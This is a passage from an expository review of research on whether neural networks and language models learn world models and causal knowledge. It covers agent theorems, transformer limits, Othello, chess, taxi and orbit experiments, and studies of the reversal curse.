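The two suppositions supply all the causal information in the example. If nobody in the town has ever hosed the road, the town's records support neither supposition, so the example is consistent with the hierarchy theorem. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner don't claim that it contradicts the theorem. They show how naive use of probability goes wrong, and they regard the causal tools as useful but unnecessary.

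If they are right, a network trained to predict needs data or assumptions that cover interventions as well as passive observation, but it does not need a special causal component. A network trained on a mixture of observations and labelled experiments could learn the effect of each intervention the same way it learns everything else.

### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether an agent could cope with new conditions without learning causes. They studied agents that see part of their environment, make one decision and receive a payoff. The conditions change when someone intervenes on the environment, for example by setting a variable to a constant, shifting its value or flipping it. An intervention may also be a mixture, which changes the environment with some probability and otherwise leaves it alone.

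"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proved that if an agent decides optimally under all mixtures of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff. The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes.

Suppose an agent bets every evening on whether the road will be wet the next morning, with equal stakes on both sides. The road is normally wet on 28% of mornings, so the agent bets on "dry". Now someone announces that the road will be hosed with probability q. The chance of a wet road becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.28, which passes one half when q is about 0.306. An observer who sees the agent switch its bet at that point can calculate the 28% without observing the road.

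The observer can then repeat the procedure in conditions where it never rains. Only the water cart wets the road, on 10% of mornings, and the switch comes at about q = 0.444. The switching point has moved, so rain affects the road. If the agent bets on rain instead, and the announcement concerns artificial rain, the switch comes at q = 0.375 whether or not anyone hoses the road, so a wet road does not cause rain. The observer can learn the direction of the effect from the agent's bets, but not from records of rain and wet roads.

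Real agents are not optimal. Richens and Everitt measure the shortfall as regret, the difference between the agent's expected payoff and the best it could achieve. They proved that if the regret stays small under every mixture, an observer can still recover an approximate causal model. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from it. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make decisions with small regret.

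Several conditions limit the result. The agent must do well under a very large set of interventions, and the cleanest version of the theorem assumes the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Its decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers classification and forecasting but not most of what a robot does. The theorem also holds only for almost all environments, because in some finely balanced ones a variable can change without altering the best decision.

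Richens and Everitt's result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem. If adapting to interventions requires causal knowledge, and observations don't provide it, then an agent trained only on observations is not guaranteed to adapt, as they conclude themselves. An agent that does adapt must have got the missing information from experiments, built-in assumptions or, for a language model, other people's reports.

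### Agents that pursue long goals

A later theorem deals with agents that do change their surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that an intelligent agent can do without an internal model because the world is its own best model.

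The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

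The theorem puts a limit on the error in what an observer can learn about the environment from the agent's choices:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the observer's estimate of it. The agent can handle goals up to depth n. For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 54% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would reach 60% of the time.

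For an action that works half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound at goal depth 51 is √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. At depth 501, the bound is √(0.5 / 450), or about 0.033. If the goals are long enough, the estimate is still fairly accurate for an agent that is much worse than the best possible one. With δ = 0.9 and depth 501, the bound is 0.1.

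For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long goals without having learned whether an event with a 1% probability can happen at all.

### Reading a model from either-or goals

The proof again depends on observing when an agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer gives it a goal that it can reach in either of two ways. It can turn left and then push the door on 50 separate occasions, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can turn right and do the same, with the door opening more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose the more likely outcome, and its first turn shows which one it chose.

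When k is small, a perfect robot turns right, because the door will probably open more than k times. As the observer raises k, the robot switches to turning left at k = 15, the median number of openings, and 15 out of 50 gives the probability of 30%. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the bound includes δ. Each push adds two sub-goals (reach the door and push, then get the required result), and the first turn adds one, so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. The observer needs only about 50 of these goals, one for each value of k, so the robot's behaviour can reveal the probability even if the robot isn't good at every goal.

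The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues proved that no method can infer a world model from such an agent's choices. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state in the next step, but not how likely that is. If all actions were equally likely to succeed, any choice would be optimal, so the choice would not reveal whether that probability was 0, 1 or anything in between. An agent needs a world model only when it has to compare different sequences of steps.

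Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Goals of depth 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only slightly, to 0.031. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the estimates were still good because the agents did well on average.

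The experiment is less informative about end-to-end training because its agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit model of the environment and calculated its choices from that model. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from outside, but not that a network trained without an explicit model acquires one.

### Agents with partial information

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that randomize, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that turned left or right with equal probability would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success on these either-or goals, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The bound is also looser, at about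 0.046 instead of 0.033 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 501.

The extension to partial information is stranger, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times, which is as good as any other method. Its only informed decision is the first turn, and for that it has to know how likely the door is to open. It may then reach the goal without ever finding out.

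Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. If all states look alike, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the environment. A penalty for slowness might also undermine the proof, because random wandering would no longer be the best strategy. Real agents usually have deadlines and judge success by what they can see, so this extension gives only limited support for conclusions about them.

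Cifuentes also proved a stronger result for deterministic agents that see the full state. Goals with just two alternative sequences are enough, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

### Knowledge in behaviour and knowledge in use

These theorems prove that the information is in the agent's policy, a list of what it would do for every goal in every situation. Richens and colleagues say that they do not prove that the agent uses a world model, for example to plan. A table that stored the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner, although Li and colleagues would hesitate to say such a table has a world model.

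A neural network's activations must carry enough information to produce the policy. But that information could be spread across the network's responses to thousands of goals, so a probe applied to a single response might not find it.

The recovered model may also contain little causal knowledge. It predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, which is some causal knowledge, but it need not include causal links between things that happen at the same time step. If each state records whether it rained overnight and whether the road is wet, a transition rule can predict the next morning's record correctly without representing which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

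Nobody has shown that a language model meets the theorem's conditions, which are a minimum success rate on a whole family of long goals and an environment with finitely many states and unchanging rules. A language model may do well on some long tasks and fail on others that look similar, and the situations it deals with have no agreed list of states. The theorem is better read as a constraint on future systems. If a system becomes reliable at long tasks of every kind in some environment, its behaviour will contain an accurate model of that environment.

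Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build explicit world models, since a general agent has to learn a world model anyway and an explicit one is easier to plan with and inspect. But the theorem can also support end-to-end training. It holds for any architecture, so a sufficiently competent end-to-end network would contain a world model without a separate component for it. The theorem does not establish which approach would need less data to reach that competence.

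### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A network that holds the right model still has to draw conclusions from it. Almost all large language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer text gives each layer more parallel work but does not add layers. The fixed number of layers limits how many reasoning steps the network can perform in sequence before it produces its next token.

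William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They considered transformers whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, which is a reasonable idealization of real ones. They proved that fixed-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. The problems these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

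A transformer of fixed depth probably cannot keep track of shuffled cups in one pass for lists of swaps of every length. The task starts with five different cups in a row and a long list of pairs to swap, one after another. The rule is simple enough for a patient child to follow, but finding the final order is among the hardest problems in a complexity class called NC¹. Most researchers believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, the class that contains everything such a transformer can compute in one pass. If they are right, more layers would allow the transformer to handle longer lists, but some lists would always be too long. The network could therefore represent the swap rule perfectly and still get the final order wrong.

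A chain of thought removes this obstacle. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, every step is easy, and the text serves as its memory. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the chain adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can track any system with a fixed, finite set of states, including the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

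These results describe what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting. They also apply beyond end-to-end language models. If Bengio and Hu's separate inference machine were a transformer of fixed depth that answered in one pass, it would have the same limit, however good the world model it had learned from.

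## Experiments on small networks trained in known worlds

To test what a network learns from ordinary training, researchers choose a world whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a city's streets, and record events in it as sequences of tokens. They train a network from scratch to predict the next token, without giving it the rules, and then compare what it has learned with the world the sequences describe. They can't make this comparison as precisely with a commercial language model, because they can't write down the true state of everything its training text describes.

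*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) proposed chess for this purpose. In a suitable notation, an unfinished move can test whether a network is tracking the board, because the legal ways to complete the move depend on which piece is moving. The networks' completions suggested that they did track the board, but the study did not examine how.

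### Boards that researchers could read and edit

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied the internals of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer they trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 human games, mostly from championships. Each move was a token for one of the 60 playable squares, and the tokens gave no information about which squares are neighbours.

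The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because the researchers also trained a network without any of the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, about a quarter of the total, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

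A small nonlinear probe could read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes' error rates never fell below 20%, which left some doubt about whether the network or the nonlinear probe was working out the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by finding that linear probes succeed if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it can use the same rule for both if it represents the discs relative to the player about to move.

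Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this board. They left the list of moves unchanged, adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square, and then let the remaining layers run. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, and that therefore could not have appeared in the training data, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

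These results came from random games, and the same methods worked poorly on the network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had been trained on too few games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Linear probes on this network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

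Karvonen then edited the network's internal board to delete a piece that the network was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit was imprecise, however, and in one example it also blurred the network's representation of other pawns.

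The chess network also represented the players' skill, which a list of moves does not state. A linear probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. When games began with 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7% of them. Adding a pattern associated with strong players to its activations raised this to 43.2%, so the network already had the knowledge to play better. One likely explanation is that it processed the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to follow, since it was trained to predict moves rather than to win.

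Later work has replicated the Othello result in other architectures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They report that all seven models learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy, and learned very similar features.

### Good directions from a bad map

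A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly while encoding no information about the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven suggests only legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

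Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or east, through streets with 4,580 intersections. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. All three did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were possible, and the transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from that transformer's activations 91% of the time.

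The researchers then tested whether each network treated equivalent histories alike. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same options, whichever routes they took to get there. For each pair of such routes, the researchers generated 30 continuations of one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The network trained on shortest routes passed for only 10% of pairs, and the one trained on random walks passed for 50%.

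This test is demanding, since one unlikely turn in any of the 30 continuations is enough to fail it. The random-walk network scored 100% when the comparison covered only the next turn, so its rules were consistent over one step and the disagreements appeared over longer stretches.

The researchers reconstructed the map that the random-walk network had learned from 6,400 routes it generated. Their method added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers also reconstructed a map from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors in following a correct map do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

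The researchers also tested detours. They sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination, so someone with a street map would have been able to plan a new route. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. With detours at 10% of turns, it fell to 8%.

### Why a readable state is not enough

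Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests from their taxi study on both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed, while the version trained on championship games failed completely. The Othello and taxi studies therefore may not contradict each other, although they seem to.

| Network | Training sequences | Legal next step | Equivalent histories treated alike | Valid after random detours at 10% of steps |
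|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 20 million | 99.99% | 98% | 97% |
| Othello, human games | about 112,000 | 94.8% | 0% | 5% |
| Taxi, random walks | 91 million | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 2.9 million | nearly 100% | 10% | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 31 million | nearly 100% | 5% | 3% |

Probes would not have revealed these differences. A nonlinear probe recovered the board from the championship network's activations with an error rate of 9.4%, far lower than from an untrained network's. A probe can succeed as long as the activations contain the current state, whatever else they contain. Treating equivalent histories alike also requires that nothing else about the history affect which continuations the network accepts. A network can represent both the current intersection and traces of the route that led there, and both can influence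 its next turns.

The training data probably account for much of the difference. In a random game almost any legal move may come next, so a network predicts best by learning the rules. Strong play and efficient taxi routes cover only a small part of what is legal, and a network can predict them well from patterns that hold within that part. The amount of data also matters, and the networks trained on random sequences had the most. But quantity alone was not enough, since 31 million routes with simulated traffic produced no better map than 2.9 million without it. Karvonen's chess networks show that training on human games can produce an accurate and usable representation of the board. But that study came before the test of equivalent histories, so it doesn't show whether those networks would pass it.

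This evidence partly supports Bengio and Hu's worry that a single network can learn an overcomplicated model of the world. The taxi networks learned a model much more complicated than the true street map. But networks with the same architecture and training objective learned nearly coherent rules for Othello from more varied data.

### Planets without gravity

An astronomer can predict where a planet will be without knowing why it moves. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's description doesn't cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law or only how to predict the orbits.

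Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

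For a larger set of systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to match the network's answers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method with direct access to masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

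That comparison gives the simple method an advantage, because the network had to infer these quantities from positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so positions alone do not determine the force. The researchers partly compensated by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the network then only had to work out how the force varies with distance, but it still failed.

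The study found something similar in Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. In those cases the network had recovered "enough of" the board to do what it was trained for. This partial knowledge still helped with the new task of saying which player had more discs. A transformer trained on Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

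### Changing the inputs and the training objective

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of its design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for two random words. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, a linear readout of the token representations recovered positions with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered positions, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud, and it is hard to compute a force from such distorted distances.

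Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less well. Two recent positions are enough to predict the next one using Newton's laws, because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

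This weakens the claim that a transformer can't learn the relevant physics, but it doesn't overturn the original result. In the new experiment every planet orbited the same star, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the star's mass. The evidence came from probes, whereas the original study tested whether the network could apply the law to a new task. The researchers also used their knowledge of physics when they limited the network to two positions. When it was given a long history, the network learned Kepler's description and predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone didn't favor the causal account.

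Other researchers have tried changing what the network predicts. In multi-token prediction, the network is trained to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one. They hope it will learn to represent two histories in the same way if both lead to the same future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that the network does learn this, but that multi-token prediction can also teach it false shortcuts.

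The smallest example from Zhong and colleagues has two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. A network trained to predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. When training strengthens the link from A to E, it also strengthens a direct step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Zhong and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the network's representation of a future step to match the one it forms later, after receiving the intervening tokens.

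On the shortest taxi routes, the improvements were small. Predicting eight tokens ahead with this correction raised the score for treating equivalent histories alike from 10.8% to 14.3%, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours from 69.2% to 73.3%. But the network's precision in telling different states apart fell from 35.7% to 28.5%. In the earlier taxi study, the network trained on random walks scored five times as high on equivalent histories as the one trained on shortest routes, but it was also larger and had far more data.

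### Learning to experiment by imitation

The taxi and orbit networks learned from sequences that contained no experiments. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a network can learn about causes from such data, but it allows a network to learn more from records of someone else's interventions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility in a simulated world of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next.

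In the training data, an expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected. The expert then received a goal, such as making variable E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The network learned only to imitate the expert's recorded actions. In every training episode, variable D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the network in worlds where changing D was the best way to raise E. The network ran its own experiments, found that D affected E, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler strategies, such as following correlations or repeating the earlier action that had produced the largest value.

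The network had therefore learned a method of finding causes that it could apply to a link it had never encountered. To do so, it had to intervene during the test rather than only watch. In another experiment, with ten variables, it learned to use hints about which five mattered and experimented only on those, even for combinations it had not seen in training.

Explanations could also supply information that the data lacked. In one task, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the examples didn't show which difference mattered. In later tests, the unusual colour, shape and texture each belonged to a different object, and networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unusual shape. This is relevant to language models because people's reports of experiments usually include explanations.

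The 2023 study also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could experiment to find which feature of an object mattered, even when that feature had never been the answer in the examples. It did so only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues stress that their causal worlds were small and contained no loops, and that active learning can still be much more effective than imitation.

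A network can also learn causal rules directly from text. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, trained a transformer with 67 million parameters on short problems such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The training chains had three to six variables, but the network could then answer questions about chains of seven to fifteen variables and about branching structures. The training data again had to be varied. A network trained only on chains with every arrow pointing forward handled longer chains but not branches, and reversing some of the arrows in the training data solved this.

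The same kind of training raised the accuracy of an existing language model, Llama-3.1 8B, from 30% to 70% on questions about which variables become independent once others are known, even though it had not trained on that benchmark. These problems state the causal links in the text, so the network only has to draw conclusions from them. In Bengio and Hu's terms, the prompt is the world model and the network is the inference machine. The experiment is therefore evidence that networks can learn general rules for causal inference, but not that they can identify the right causal links to apply them to.

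### From toy worlds to frontier models

In some ways, the networks in these experiments have an easier task than learning about the real world. Every Othello game in the training data obeys the rules, and random games cover far more of what the rules allow than purposeful play does. Most text is more like the championship games or the taxi routes, since people write about what they find useful or interesting and leave out most of what could happen. If this difference in coverage is what matters, language models could know a great deal about common situations and still have incoherent rules for uncommon ones.

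In other ways the networks had a harder task than a language model does. Othello-GPT had no rulebook, and the taxi networks had no map, street names or descriptions of the city. A language model's training text includes all of these, along with Newton's law. The game and taxi networks also had to choose each step in a single pass. A model that writes a chain of thought could note the current intersection after every turn and plan the next turn from there, so its choice would depend less on the route it had taken.

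The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a separate world model would do better. The taxi study used the actual street map as its ideal standard, and the successful method in the orbit study received the true state of each solar system. Neither study trained a separate world model on the same sequences to see whether it would learn a more coherent map or the correct law of gravity.

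Researchers have tried a few of the same tests on large language models. The taxi study gave several of them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time, often accepting a further clue after one set and rejecting it after the other. GPT-4 could write out its reasoning in this test, so a chain of thought did not guarantee consistency, at least in a model of that generation.

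The orbit study included a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the Sun at the origin, and the true force at ten of them. The prompt labeled these values "outcomes" and did not mention force. Within one orbit, the force equals a constant divided by the squared distance from the Sun, so one known value is enough to calculate the rest. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. Newton's law appears many times in the text these models learned from, so they most likely did not recognize that it applied.

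## Experiments on storing, retrieving and combining facts

Newton's law was certainly in the training data of the reasoning models that failed to apply it to a planet's orbit, so a wrong answer does not always mean that a network lacks the knowledge. A language model asked where a novelist's wife was born may fail because it never stored who the wife is, or because it stored this in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. It may also give the wife's name and her birthplace when asked for each, but fail to combine them. A separate world model couldn't supply a fact it had never learned either, so Bengio and Hu's argument depends on failures of retrieval and combination.

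### Memorized biographies

To tell these failures apart, researchers need to know exactly what the training text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Almost none of the facts can be inferred from another, so the biographies test recall without reasoning. This is one reason *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reused them.

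Allen-Zhu and Li trained small transformers from scratch on the biographies of a group of people. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The training data included the biographies of the people in the test, but no questions about them.

A network trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. A larger network and 1,350 passes through the data did not solve the problem, but more varied text did.

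| Training text for each person | Correct answers about people in the test |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, same order | 41% |
| One set of six sentences, shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, each shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about half the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

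When each person had one biography with the facts in a fixed order, a probe of the network's internal state could hardly predict the employer (about 2% accuracy) until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The network had learned to produce the employer after the details that came before it in the biography, so a question that gave only the name did not retrieve it. When each person had five biographies with the facts in shuffled order, a probe could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

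The network trained on single biographies is a good example of what Bengio and Hu describe, because its knowledge was tied to one way of using it. But the same architecture, trained to predict the next token in more varied text, stored the facts in a usable form, so this failure came from the data. When only some people had several biographies, accuracy also rose for those who had one.

### Facts learned in one direction

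Varied wording is not always enough for a model to retrieve a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. The largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, which came first in the training sentences, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

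Berglund and colleagues also tried different model sizes and included other facts in both orders in the training data, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible, but neither helped. Yet GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

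The reversal curse supports Bengio and Hu better than the single biographies do. A database that records a link between a composer and a piece of music can be searched from either end, whereas a network trained to predict the next token learns to get from the first item to the second. However, changes to the training objective or data reduce the problem without adding a separate store of knowledge:

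- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversals than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.
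- *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a change to the fine-tuning data that involves no reversed text. It took a model with 1 billion parameters to 50% on reversals, and a shortcut that the model learned kept it from going higher.

Keeping knowledge and inference in the same weights therefore does not inevitably cause the curse. But a network that has to learn each direction separately may store the same fact twice, which is the kind of waste Bengio and Hu object to.

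The gap is much smaller in recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it. The result could also arise because a multiple-choice question puts the right answer in the prompt, which would let a model start from each option and look up the fact in the direction it learned.

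### The same facts in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, which stores them in its weights, with putting the same facts in its prompt. The experiments used several sets of facts. For the largest sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with very long prompts.

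When asked about the celebrities from the reversal study, the model was almost always right if the facts were in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, even though it only had to rank the correct name above three others. It preferred names that appeared at the end of training sentences, whatever the question.

Another set described 110 categories of animals and objects in nonsense words. For example, if gruds are abmes and all abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. The model again made better reversals and deductions from the prompt than after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning alone now produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts about the same categories also helped to identify the answer. Most real knowledge is similarly connected, so experiments on isolated sentences about fictional celebrities may exaggerate the reversal curse. When the training text stated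 only which larger category something belonged to, the model performed poorly at inferring the rest with either method.

The prompt again stands in for Bengio and Hu's world model, so this study is one of the closest available comparisons between separate and merged knowledge. Separate knowledge usually worked better, probably because the model can work out what a question requires when the relevant sentences are in the prompt. Fine-tuning makes the training sentences more probable, but its objective doesn't require the model to work out what follows from them. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a difference in access. The reversed fact is implicit in the data, but making it usable takes computation.

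The researchers therefore moved this computation into training. A language model read the documents and wrote rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that connected one document with another, and the researchers added this text to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and often better. The study tested only one model and used mostly nonsense words, which may have made the facts in the prompt harder to use.

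This remedy closely resembles the amortized inference that Bengio and Hu recommend, and it supports their advice to train on questions asked of a source of knowledge. But here the source was a collection of documents, and an ordinary language model did everything else.

### Answers that a model recognizes but does not give

A network may also contain evidence of the right answer while generating a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

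K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

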